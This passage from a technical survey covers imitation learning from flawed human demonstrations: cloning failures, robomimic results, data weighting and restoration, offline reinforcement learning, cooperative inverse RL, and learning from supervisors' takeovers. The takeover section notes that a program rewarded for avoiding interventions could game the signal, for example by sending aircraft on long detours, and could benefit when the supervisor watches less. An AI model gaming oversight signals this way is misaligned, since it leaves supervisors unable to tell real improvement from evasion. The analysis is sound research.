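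The error is smallest at a = 0, so the clone sends the aircraft straight on into the conflict, which no controller did. Copying either group exactly would double the error to 1,800. Maximising the log-probability also gives a = 0 if the policy's distribution over actions is a single bell curve of fixed width.

Cloning reproduces an operator's consistent bad habits. In the earlier example, the controller picked the worse of two options 90% of the time. A clone that takes the controller's most common action would pick it every time. Pooling the logs of many controllers helps only if most of them lack the habit. If they all learned it from the same instructor, the logs contain no evidence that it is a mistake.

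Some recordings contain a failure followed by a recovery, as when a person steering a robot arm misses an object, backs off and tries again. A clone trained on the whole recording learns to miss as well as to recover. Deleting the recording also removes the recovery, which is rare in skilled operators' logs and which the clone will need after its own mistakes. The engineer therefore has to separate the good parts of the recording from the bad parts.

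### The robomimic experiments

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared learning methods on recordings of people with different levels of skill. Their study, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, and its datasets are known as robomimic. The demonstrators controlled robot arms remotely in tasks such as lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can into a bin (Can) and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square).

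For each of these tasks, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations. Another dataset held 300 demonstrations, 50 from each of six operators. Mandlekar and colleagues graded two of the six as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse", based on experience. Operators with lower grades took longer to complete the tasks. Lift and Can also had a dataset generated by a program at different stages of its reinforcement learning training, so it mixed good and bad runs.

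The table gives success rates in per cent when the learner received the exact positions of objects. BCQ and CQL are offline reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from a fixed log that includes rewards.

| Task and demonstrator | Plain clone | Clone with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, program | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| Can, program | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Can, one operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
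| Can, six operators | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Square, one operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Square, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |

On Square, the plain clone did much worse when trained on six operators than on one, despite having 100 more demonstrations. The clone with memory, a recurrent network that also uses earlier observations, lost only six points, possibly because recent observations show which way of doing the task it has started, so it can continue that way instead of blending several.

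The operators' skill also affected the results. With 100 demonstrations of Square from the "better" pair, the plain clone succeeded in 58.7% of attempts, compared with 22.0% for the "worse" pair. Adding the "worse" demonstrations to the "better" ones lowered the plain clone's success to 46.7% but raised that of the clone with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. Adding demonstrations from the "okay" pair instead helped the clone with memory only slightly more, raising its success to 74.0%. Poor demonstrations can therefore help if the model can use them, though less than good ones do. With 200 demonstrations from the single experienced operator, the clone with memory succeeded in 84.0% of attempts.

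The study is unusually relevant because its demonstrations contain real human imperfections. However, the six operators differed in both skill and strategy, so comparing one operator with six can't separate the effects of skill from those of strategy.

The figures are also optimistic because Mandlekar and colleagues tested each clone in the simulator at many points during training and reported its best result. Choosing the version with the lowest error on held-out recordings, or the last version, gave success rates 10% to 100% lower. An engineer with a power grid simulator could test versions the same way, but an engineer with only a log of dispatchers' decisions would have no good way to choose between them.

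### Policies that allow several answers

The clone that flew straight on failed because it had to give one answer. A mixture policy can give several:

π(a | s) = Σₖ pₖ(s) · N(a; μₖ(s), σₖ(s)²)

N is a bell curve with centre μₖ and width σₖ, and pₖ is the probability of choosing curve k. In the example, training would put one curve at 30 degrees left and another at 30 degrees right, each with probability one half. The robomimic clones with memory used such a mixture. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced it with a single predicted action, the success rate on a two-armed task demonstrated by several people fell by 58% of its previous value.

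A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise in small steps until an action, or a short sequence of actions, remains. Different starting numbers can lead to different actions, so the designer needn't fix the number of alternatives beforehand. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a diffusion policy with a clone trained on squared error, using the same expert recordings for both. On a task with several valid strategies, in which a robot pushes two blocks into two zones, the diffusion policy succeeded in 83.6% of attempts and the squared-error clone in 34.4%. But the diffusion policy did worse on two other tasks. It inserted a peg into a tight hole in 53.6% of attempts, compared with 66.4% for the squared-error clone, and hammered in a nail in 79.2%, compared with 96.0%.

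A clone's instructions to different aircraft must also be compatible. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on, and half the controllers turn both left while the other half turn both right. Both solutions work. But a clone that chooses each turn independently will send one aircraft left and the other right half the time, and because they face each other, both will move to the same side. The policy therefore has to represent the pair of instructions as one action.

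This repair needs no extra labels, but it needs enough recordings to learn every strategy, and it assumes that each strategy is acceptable. If a third of controllers have a bad habit, an accurate mixture gives that habit a third of the probability.

### Weighting, filtering and restoring

To reduce the influence of bad habits, an engineer can give each recorded decision a weight w and choose the policy that maximises

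Σ w(s, a) · log π(a | s)

Giving every recorded decision a weight of 1 is ordinary cloning, and giving some a weight of 0 filters them out. Suppose 80 recorded decisions follow a bad habit and the other 20 take a better action. With equal weights, the clone gives the better action a probability of 20%. If each habitual decision gets a weight of 0.1, the 80 count as 8, and the better action's probability rises to 20/28, or 71%.

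*Offline Imitation Learning with Model-based Reverse Augmentation* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reviews several methods that use a small set of trusted expert recordings to weight the data in a larger set of unknown quality. DWBC, for example, trains a classifier to recognise decisions in the larger set that resemble the expert's, and gives these more weight. DemoDICE favours situations and actions that the expert's policy would produce.

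Resemblance to an expert is a poor measure of a demonstration's quality when the trusted recordings show only some of the good strategies. If every trusted controller turns left, competent controllers who turn right will look like bad ones. In the two-block task, Yang and colleagues measured 26.0% success for DWBC and 3.6% for DemoDICE, both below the 34.4% for a plain clone trained only on the expert recordings. DemoDICE did well on several other tasks, so the comparison suggests a specific weakness with multiple strategies or stages.

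Without trusted recordings, a method can rely on the majority of decisions. In 2021, Sasaki and Yamashina did this by weighting each decision by the probability that an earlier version of the clone gave it. If 70% of decisions in a situation are the same, weighting by the first clone's probabilities raises that action's share to 84%, and a second round raises it to 93%. This filters out more random slips, but if the 70% come from a bad habit, it strengthens the habit.

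Filtering can work very well when the rule is good. Yang and colleagues wrote rules that rated each step of their recordings, then kept only stretches with a minimum number of good steps in a row. In a task where a robot sweeps a block aside, requiring at least two good steps left a set in which 22.7% of samples came from the expert, and a plain clone trained on it succeeded in 53.3% of attempts. Requiring at least ten raised the expert's share to 84.3%, and the same kind of clone succeeded in 94.7% of attempts.

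But filtering also discards any useful information in the poor recordings, which still show how the system responds to bad decisions. Shao and colleagues train a model on all the recordings to predict, from a given situation, an earlier one that could have led to it. Working backwards from situations the expert visited, the model generates artificial runs that end there. They then use reinforcement learning on these runs to train the policy to return to those situations. The recorded actions needn't be good for this, but the model of the system must be accurate.

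Another approach is to repair the recordings. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, do this in five steps:

1. Two networks learn to compress and reconstruct the recorded data, one for states and one for actions.
2. An outlier test compares how crowded the surroundings of each compressed state or action are with those of its neighbours. The half that fits in best counts as clean.
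3. Diffusion models train on pairs in which both parts are clean, and learn to remove noise from a state given its action, or from an action given its state.
4. Where only one part of a pair is suspect, another network estimates how noisy it is. The program keeps it if the noise is small and restores it otherwise. Pairs with two suspect parts are discarded.
5. Any imitation method can then train on the result.

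Chen and colleagues tested restoration on demonstrations from programs trained by reinforcement learning, after adding random noise to some of the states and actions. In a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up an object, they added noise to 20% of the states and actions, and restoration raised the success rate of plain behavioral cloning from 44.4% to 90.5%. In a harder task, rotating a block in a robot hand, they added noise to 40%, and restoration raised the success rate only from 45.6% to 51.7%.

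This is synthetic noise, and human errors may look different. A controller's bad habit produces many similar decisions, so an outlier test would count it as normal. A rare but correct emergency instruction might look like an outlier. Grasping an object is also rare within a run, and Chen and colleagues designed the outlier test to preserve such actions. The method's performance also depends on what share of the samples the engineer treats as clean. Using the best-fitting 50% gave the 90.5% success rate, but using 40% gave 32.6%, and using 90% gave 53.8%.

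Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, make more selective use of poor recordings. Training a diffusion policy involves adding different amounts of noise to recorded action sequences:

A_t = A₀ + σ_t · Z

A₀ is the recorded sequence, Z is random noise and σ_t is its strength, which grows with t. The policy learns to recover A₀ from the noisy version, A_t. A skilled and a clumsy operator might move a robot arm along the same route, with the clumsy operator's hand wavering by a centimetre. Adding ten centimetres of noise to both recordings makes them hard to tell apart, but both still show the route. The clumsy recording can therefore help teach the overall plan, which the policy learns at high noise, without teaching the wavering.

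In other recordings, someone may grasp objects well but put them in the wrong bin. These recordings are useful at low noise instead, where the policy learns short movements and depends little on distant parts of the sequence. Wei and colleagues therefore train on good recordings at every noise level, and on poor ones only when the noise level is below one threshold or above another.

They tested this on noisy movements, differences between simulation and reality, recordings of the wrong task, and Open X-Embodiment, a collection of 2.4 million robot episodes of mixed quality. With this collection, their method outperformed ordinary weighting of good and poor data by up to 33% on two real robot tasks. The mixture is realistic, but it also combines different robots and tasks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of human error.

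The method needs a set of good recordings and suitable thresholds. It also assumes that actions form smooth, continuous sequences in which most variation is slow. Steering a robot arm fits this assumption better than issuing occasional radio instructions.

### Rankings, retries and critiques

Weighted cloning can pick the best behaviour in the log, but it has no means of looking for something better. Rankings make this possible. T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from recordings that somebody has ranked from worst to best. It trains a reward function r so that better recordings get higher totals, using

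P(τ₂ better than τ₁) = exp R(τ₂) / (exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂))

where R(τ) is the sum of r over recording τ. A reinforcement learner then looks for a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible.

Suppose an instructor ranks three recorded hours of similar traffic. The worst had 6 minutes inside the safety buffer and 12 minutes of delay, the next had 4 and 8, and the best had 2 and 4. A reward that falls as either quantity rises fits this ranking. That reward would be higher still for an hour with 1 minute inside the buffer and 2 of delay, so a learner maximizing it would try to improve on the best demonstration.

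Extrapolation can also go wrong. If the better hours happened to contain fewer radio instructions, a reward for saying less would fit the ranking as well as the intended reward, and the best policy under it would be to give no instructions at all. It would help to have recordings that the two rewards rank differently, and an instructor to check the behavior that the learned reward favors.

Brown and colleagues' later method, D-REX, produces the rankings automatically. It trains a clone, lets it act with increasing amounts of random noise, and ranks the runs with less noise higher. This requires a simulator or somewhere else to run the clone, and it assumes that noise makes performance worse. That assumption is reasonable for a skilled clone, but if the clone has a bad habit, random actions may improve its performance, and D-REX would still rank those runs lower.

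Rankings can also apply to moments within one run. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gets these rankings from the operator's retries. An annotator marks the moment when the operator starts to correct a mistake. The method then trains a value function V, which estimates progress between 0 and 1, to be lower at that moment than shortly before or shortly after it. Away from retries, V learns to rise with time in successful runs.

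The value function then supplies weights for cloning. If V rises by r over a short stretch of actions, and the average rise in the dataset is μ with a standard deviation of σ, the weight is

(r − μ + 2σ) / 4σ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

A stretch gets a weight of 0.5 if V rises by the average amount, and 0 if the rise is at least two standard deviations below average, as in a bad grasp. The recovery from a bad grasp gets a high weight.

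Qin and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with human demonstrations that contained mistakes and corrections. They annotated 30 recordings per task to train the value function, then used it to weight another 200 (80 for the simplest task). They ran each policy 20 times on each task.

| Task | Plain clone | Weights from progress only | Weights from retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
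| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |

With 20 attempts, a difference of five percentage points is a single attempt, but the average improvement from 41% to 80% is much too large to explain this way. The extra information also takes little effort to collect, because the start of a correction is usually easy to see. However, it covers only mistakes that the operator noticed, so it misses bad habits that the operator is content with and never corrects.

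Yang and colleagues replace the numerical weight with a verbal critique. They use hand-written rules to describe the stage of the task at each recorded step, whether the action is good and how to adjust the movement. They train a small language model to predict this description from the state and action. Training then penalises the policy when the language model assigns the description of the expert's action a lower probability given the policy's action than given the expert's.

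In a simulated task of placing a lid on a box, critiques raised a plain clone's success rate from 54.8% to 80.4%. In the two-block task, they raised it from 34.4% to 47.2%, far below the 83.6% that the diffusion policy reached without critiques. A policy that could represent several strategies therefore helped more on that task than a richer description of each action.

Most of the new information comes from the people who wrote the rules. When Yang and colleagues used o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to write the critiques for the lid task, success was 55.2%, about the same as when they shuffled the original critiques. Success rose to 61.6% when they used a larger language model to learn the critiques. o4-mini's advice on movement matched the rules only 18.8% of the time, and stronger models may do better. The poor data in these experiments ranged from nearly expert to random behaviour,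 but few human operators act at random.

### When to use offline reinforcement learning

If the log includes rewards, an engineer can use offline reinforcement learning instead of cloning. It estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of each action by moving the estimate towards

r(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the situation that followed. This can combine the good parts of different runs. Suppose one controller resolves a first conflict with 1 minute of delay and a second with 6, while another needs 5 minutes for the first and 2 for the second. Both total 7 minutes, so a ranking of whole runs by delay would treat them as equal. If the traffic between the two conflicts is similar in both runs, offline reinforcement learning can join the first half of one to the second half of the other, for a total of 3 minutes.

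The weakness is the maximum over a′, which includes actions nobody took. Their estimated values are guesses, and the maximum tends to select guesses that are too high. BCQ therefore limits the maximum to actions similar to those in the log, and CQL lowers its estimates for actions unlike those in the log.

Aviral Kumar and colleagues compared offline reinforcement learning with behavioral cloning in 2022. They argued that offline reinforcement learning can outperform cloning even with expert data, for instance when only a few moments in a task require a precise choice. They also found that offline reinforcement learning on noisy data can outperform cloning on expert data, especially in long tasks.

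The robomimic results are much less favourable. BCQ beat both clones on the program's mixed recordings but lost to both on the human recordings of Can and Square. Mandlekar and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which one operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one putting the can into the bin and the other tossing it outside. The reward distinguished the two. The plain clone, which received no reward, succeeded in 64.0% of attempts, compared with 44.7% for BCQ and 6.0% for CQL.

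IRIS, a method that combines estimated values with memory, reached 75.3% in that test, slightly above the 70.0% for the clone with memory. The reward was therefore usable, and Mandlekar and colleagues suggest combining value estimates with memory in future methods. The two studies may disagree partly because BCQ and CQL choose from the current situation alone, while people also act on what happened earlier, which a noisy program need not do.

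Five years later, the choice still depends on the task. Yang and colleagues tested offline reinforcement learning with rewards derived from their critiques. CQL did worse than a plain clone of the expert on all eight tasks. EDP, which combines a diffusion policy with estimated values, beat a diffusion clone of the expert on five of the eight, by at most 7 percentage points, but lost by 23 points when a robot hand had to move a ball. New methods continue to combine offline reinforcement learning with policies that can represent several behaviours, and researchers still test them on the robomimic recordings. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), for example, uses another type of such policy and 900 recordings from the six operators.

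In a control room, the main obstacle is still choosing the reward weights. An engineer with a reliable reward and varied data has good reason to try offline reinforcement learning. Behavioral cloning is the safer starting point when skilled operators have given consistent demonstrations but there is no agreed reward.

A reward also allows a learner to improve on its demonstrator through its own experience. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) presents an algorithm that follows the expert's recorded states while these seem helpful and relies on its own experience when it can do better. It obtained up to 130% more reward than standard deep reinforcement learning without a demonstrator. It has to explore, however, so for air traffic or power grids it would have to learn in a simulator.

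### Helping people give better demonstrations

All these methods take the recordings as given. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026) instead helps people to demonstrate better. Participants moved a hand-held gripper, which is more natural than steering a robot but allows movements that the robot can't reproduce. A model of the robot predicts where the robot would end up if it tried to follow each movement. The further that position is from the person's own movement, the lower the feasibility score.

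A handle vibrates when the person moves too fast or holds the gripper in an unsuitable position, and a coloured display afterwards shows which parts of the movement were infeasible. Feasibility scores also reduce the influence of infeasible movements during training. In experiments with 15 people and two tasks, this method improved imitation performance by more than 3.2 times compared with learning without the feedback.

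Real people made these errors, but they were errors only in relation to the robot. A quick movement may be a good way for a person to do the task. With the feedback, participants learned to move in a way that suited the robot, so the recordings no longer showed how they would have done the task on their own.

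## When the human adapts to the AI that is learning from them

The participants with the hand-held gripper changed their movements because a robot was going to learn from them. Nearly every method described so far assumes that the demonstrator follows a fixed policy π_op(a | s), which depends on the situation and not on whether anyone is learning from the recordings. If that is true, an engineer can pool a controller's logs from last year and last week without accounting for their age.

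A better description of a controller who works beside a learning program is π_op(a | s, m), where m is everything the controller has come to expect of the program. The log doesn't contain m, which changes from shift to shift. Besides changing how they divide their attention, controllers may accept the program's proposals, which then enter the log as the controllers' own decisions. They may also choose an action to teach the program something.

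Some methods track part of this change. Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, point out that inverse RL methods which divide a task into subtasks assume a stationary human decision process and ignore the AI's influence on it. Their own program keeps updating its estimate of which subtask the person is pursuing, and allows for the person moving on when the AI has finished one. But it still calculates the person's best action as if they were acting alone, so it can track changes in what they are doing but not in how they work.

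### Advice that returns as data

Suppose controllers resolve a certain conflict by turning an aircraft left in 60% of cases and right in 40%. A clone that proposes the most common action will always propose left. If controllers accept the proposal without thinking in half the cases and choose as before in the rest, left turns will make up 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of the new data. A clone trained on this data will assign left a probability of 80% instead of 60%, although no controller has changed their mind about which turn is better. Inverse RL with the Boltzmann model and β = 1 would raise the estimated advantage of turning left from log(60/40), about 0.4, to log(80/20), about 1.4.

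Controllers may also have reached 80% because they tried the proposal and found that it worked better. That would be real learning, and the program should keep the change. An engineer can test which explanation is right by withholding the proposal in a random sample of cases, preferably in a simulator. Without the proposal, controllers who have learned something will still turn left more often than they used to, while those who merely deferred to the program will go back to 60%. The log must also record what the program proposed each time, or nobody can tell which decisions were independent.

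Assistance with the controls changes demonstrations too. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, had 20 people fly a simulated lunar lander with and without assistance. The assistance had no information about where the person wanted to go. It let through commands that roughly agreed with what a safety controller would do, blocked the others, and took over near obstacles. People completed 96.0% of flights safely with assistance and 38.5% without it.

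In the environment without obstacles, successful assisted flights were also slower, taking 27.0 seconds on average compared with 15.5 without assistance, and ending at 7.9 metres per second compared with 23.6. A clone trained on the assisted flights learns a slower, steadier style that comes partly from the safety controller. In the hardest environment, the clone could not avoid the obstacles unless the same assistance stayed on. The recordings were still valuable because some people could not produce a single successful flight there without assistance.

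### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the operator's reaction to the learner as part of a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and θ, a parameter that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it and has to learn more from what the human does.

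Because the robot's later work counts towards the human's reward, the human gains by making θ easy to infer. The human therefore has a reason to teach, even though teaching isn't a separate goal in the game. Ordinary inverse RL assumes the human ignores this incentive and takes the most rewarding action, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the "demonstration-by-expert" assumption.

In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q to the human, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The human first makes two items in any combination while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

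A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects expert behaviour infers from this that θ is below 0.5. The average of that range is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
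|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.10 from the robot's work. Making one of each is at least as good as making two staples when 1 + 50 ≥ 92(1 − θ), or θ ≥ 41/92 (about 0.446). The same calculation for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92 (about 0.554). A human who takes the robot into account makes one of each anywhere in this range, while one who acts alone does so only at exactly 0.5. The robot's best responses stay the same if it knows these limits, so neither player has a reason to change.

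Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly instead of ones that earn the most reward. For example, a controller might resolve a conflict with an extra instruction to make the reason for the manoeuvre clearer. A program that assumes expert behaviour could then infer that the controller likes giving instructions.

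They also tested a larger problem, in which a simulated human moved around a map for half the available time and the robot then started from a random place. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. An instructive demonstration visited the other good areas as well. Over 500 random rewards in each condition, the robot inferred the reward more accurately and performed better after instructive demonstrations, even though it used ordinary maximum entropy inverse RL, which does not account for the human's teaching.

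No people took part, and the best pair of policies assumes that both players can coordinate perfectly before the game starts, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is infeasible in reality. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made larger games solvable and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational, and teaching still appeared in the solutions. The 2016 game also keeps θ constant, so the operator may change how they act but not what they want. A controller who discovers through working with the program that a smaller margin is comfortable has changed both.

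### Misjudging whether the operator is teaching

If operators sometimes teach and sometimes just do the job, the learner has to decide which they are doing. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person who just pursues the goal literal and one who chooses informative actions pedagogic. They compare the mistake of treating a literal person as pedagogic with the reverse mistake.

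In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. When grass is allowed, a literal person walks on grass and pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees somebody on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, the probability that grass is forbidden rises to 2/3. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if the person is actually literal. Mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal one only leaves the robot less sure than it could be.

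Milli and Dragan prove that this imbalance is general. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic human, R₀ for the robot that responds best to H₀, R₁ for the one that responds best to H₁, and U for their shared payoff. Then:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the type of human it assumes. The middle one holds because the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. So a robot that treats a literal human as pedagogic never does better than a robot that treats a pedagogic human as literal.

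Milli and Dragan tested this on people using recordings of 60 online participants from an earlier experiment by Ho and others. Participants moved across small maps with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either harmless or took away two points. Some participants only collected points for themselves. Others knew that a second person would learn from their demonstration, and earned a bonus based on that person's score.

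As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot, which interprets demonstrations as teaching, did worst with people who were not teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were teaching, though the difference was not significant. One reason is that the pedagogic model fitted only 70.0% of the teaching group better than the literal model did. In simulations, this mixture of people lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and barely affected the literal robot's. But 90% was still above the literal robot's accuracy in the same simulations, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

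Improving the model's predictions did not solve the problem. A model can predict actions better overall and still infer the goal less accurately. Suppose one action occurs only under goal X, another only under goal Y, and a third under both. Only the third leaves the goal in doubt. A model may predict the first two very well but misjudge how much more common the third is under one goal than under the other.

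These participants were teaching another person and got no feedback from a robot. Operators who see how a program responds may become more consistent teachers, but until someone shows that they do, the literal reading is the safer default. Milli and Dragan suggest building learners that are easier for people to teach, which may mean simpler ones.

### What a takeover tells the learner

Once a program acts under supervision, it learns much of what it knows from interventions. Suppose the program lets two aircraft converge, and the controller takes over, turns one of them 30 degrees right and hands control back. An algorithm can learn from the turn, from the fact that the controller stepped in, or from what the controller must have expected.

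Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) designed HG-DAgger because DAgger requires experts to give the right action while they are not fully in control. A driver whose steering does not take effect as expected feels a lag and gives worse labels. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over, and the system adds what they do while in control to the training data as expert behaviour. Kelly and colleagues report better driving than with DAgger or behavioural cloning, both in simulation and with a real vehicle.

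A later experiment, in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues, 2025), shows how useful such corrections can be for a robot scooping rice from one bowl into another. All the policies began with the same 20 demonstrations, and the researchers then added either additional full demonstrations or recordings of takeovers. Each policy had ten 45-second attempts.

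| Training data | Total recording time | Average rice moved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 demonstrations | 272 s | 4.0 g |
| 40 demonstrations | 574 s | 19.8 g |
| 20 demonstrations, 20 takeovers | 378 s | 35.4 g |
| 60 demonstrations | 869 s | 41.0 g |
| 20 demonstrations, 40 takeovers | 466 s | 49.2 g |

The advantage is large at 40 recordings, but at 60 it is small compared with the variation between attempts and could be chance. However, the takeover recordings took about half as long to make.

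The assumption that the correction is expert behaviour is the weak point. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in teleoperating robots supervised a simulated robot on three robomimic tasks. Only 51.8% to 69.9% of their corrections had a higher value than the action the robot would have taken. People can correctly notice that something is going wrong and still respond with a poor movement.

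*RLIF* (2023) therefore learns from the decision to step in. The program receives a reward of, for example, −1 when a takeover happens and 0 at every other step, and reinforcement learning looks for a policy that leads to fewer takeovers. The controller has to step in when performance is poor, but can then act clumsily, because the program doesn't have to copy those actions. The algorithm must be able to learn from both the controller's actions and the program's own, and the program has to keep acting under supervision while it learns.

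But a learner that avoids takeovers can still do the job badly. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows that avoiding takeovers restricts the learner to a set of policies but doesn't necessarily identify the right one, and that supervisors differ in how much their interventions reveal. If a controller steps in only when aircraft get too close, a program could avoid every takeover by sending each aircraft on a long detour. The learner needs another source of information about delay, such as the original demonstrations.

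Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the expectation behind the takeover. A supervisor usually has to decide before seeing what the robot will do, so the decision depends on a prediction. If the supervisor would take action a_H, the probability that they step in is:

P(takeover | s, a_H) = Φ( Q(s, a_H) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c )

The average is over the actions a′ that the supervisor thinks the robot might take. c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With c = 1, a supervisor whose own action is better by 2 than the one they expect intervenes 84% of the time, compared with 31% if the difference is 0.5.

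The program starts without the values Q or the supervisor's expectations. It trains one neural network to represent those expectations and another as the policy, which also stands in for what the supervisor would do. It adjusts both to match the data on when people stepped in and what they did. Korkmaz and Bıyık convert values to probabilities by assuming that the supervisor follows the Boltzmann model, so MILE has the same trouble as that model with habits and other repeated errors.

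In four simulated tasks with few interventions, MILE matched or outperformed HG-DAgger, RLIF and three other methods. But the simulated supervisors intervened according to MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage, and RLIF had far less data than reinforcement learning usually needs. A test with a real robot arm and a human supervisor is more convincing. The arm had to fit an eight-sided block through a hole, and MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the other imitation methods hardly improved.

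Korkmaz and Bıyık then tested the formula with ten participants. It predicted their takeovers better than an ordinary neural network did, and better than always predicting no takeover, which would have been right about 60% to 70% of the time. They had first shown the participants three runs of the robot, because the method assumes that supervisors know roughly what the robot will do. This knowledge is harder to guarantee as the robot learns. A controller may keep correcting a fault that the last update removed, or trust the program in a situation where the update made it worse.

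### What silence means

Most of the time the supervisor does nothing, and the methods treat this inaction differently. HG-DAgger learns only from the periods when the person is in control. RLIF gives every uninterrupted step the same neutral reward. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), Sirius, a system for robots that learn during deployment, treats takeovers both as corrections and as evidence about trust. Sirius also copies the robot's own uninterrupted actions, with adjusted weights.

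MILE assumes that a silent supervisor expected an action good enough that stepping in wasn't worth the effort. This is more careful, because the expected action may differ from the real one. In the example with c = 1, a controller who wrongly expects the program to do exactly what they would do stays silent 84% of the time, however bad the program's next instruction is.

All these readings assume that the controller is watching. Suppose 10% of a program's instructions are bad, and an attentive controller catches 90% of those and never interrupts a good one. Only 1.1% of the instructions that pass in silence are then bad. If the controller watches only half the time, the figure rises to 5.8%. Under RLIF, the program's reward would also rise because the controller would take over less often, and the data would not show whether the program had improved or the controller was watching less. Controllers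 may well watch less as they come to trust the program, which would make silence both more common and less informative.

Late reactions cause a related problem. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) considers experts who are distracted, or who notice small errors only after they have added up. Their corrections show how to recover from a serious problem but not how to avoid it, which can make the trained policy significantly worse. An earlier method by Spencer and others counts the few steps before a takeover as bad and uninterrupted steps as acceptable. If that window is three steps long and the expert reacts eight steps after a mistake, the method counts the mistake as acceptable. A longer window would catch the mistake, but would also count good decisions in between as bad. The 2026 paper proposes using the timing and location of many takeovers to work out which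 steps were at fault.

An engineer can get some of the missing information by recording whether the supervisor was looking at the relevant aircraft, or by asking the supervisor for explicit approval of a sample of actions. UniIntervene++ instead reduces the dependence on attention by training a second program to decide when and how to intervene, with the human kept as a safety backstop. Much less of the training data then comes from the supervisor's own judgement.

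### Studies in which people and learners worked together

Experiments on mutual adaptation have mostly measured how one partner adapts to the other. The two rescue experiments by Schoonderwoerd, van den Bosch and their colleagues, for example, tested only the human's adaptation.

In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested how well trained agents coordinate with people in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves coordinated very well with each other but much less well with a clone, a model that imitates recorded human play. Agents trained with such a clone worked better with it and, by a smaller margin, with real people. This is good evidence that human recordings help a machine work with people. But the clone stayed fixed during training, so the agents adapted to players as they were in the recordings.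 The study also compared team scores and did not separately test what the players had learned.

*Human-Aware Design for Transferring Knowledge During Human-AI Co-Learning* (Koutrintzes, Spatharis and Dagioglou) describes an experiment in which a reinforcement learning agent learned while it worked with a person. The two tilted a virtual tray to roll a ball through a gap and into a hole. The person controlled one axis and the agent controlled the other, so neither could succeed alone. The only participants were two experts, each with at least 100 hours of practice at the game.

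Each expert trained a new agent three times. In one run, the team won none of the five games in its first test, but won all five in every test from the fourth onwards. The researchers then pre-trained an agent on about 3,500 recorded steps from both experts' sessions. A team with this agent won one of its first five test games and all the later ones. The experts had also practised more by then, which may account for some of the improvement.

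Updating the agent during a game disrupted the joint learning, and updating it only after many games could stall progress, so Koutrintzes and colleagues updated it after every game. They also kept only the latest 3,500 steps so that the agent would stop learning from early, poor play. When the demonstrator is changing, this also helps by removing recordings of how the person used to work, though it could also delete rare situations that still matter.

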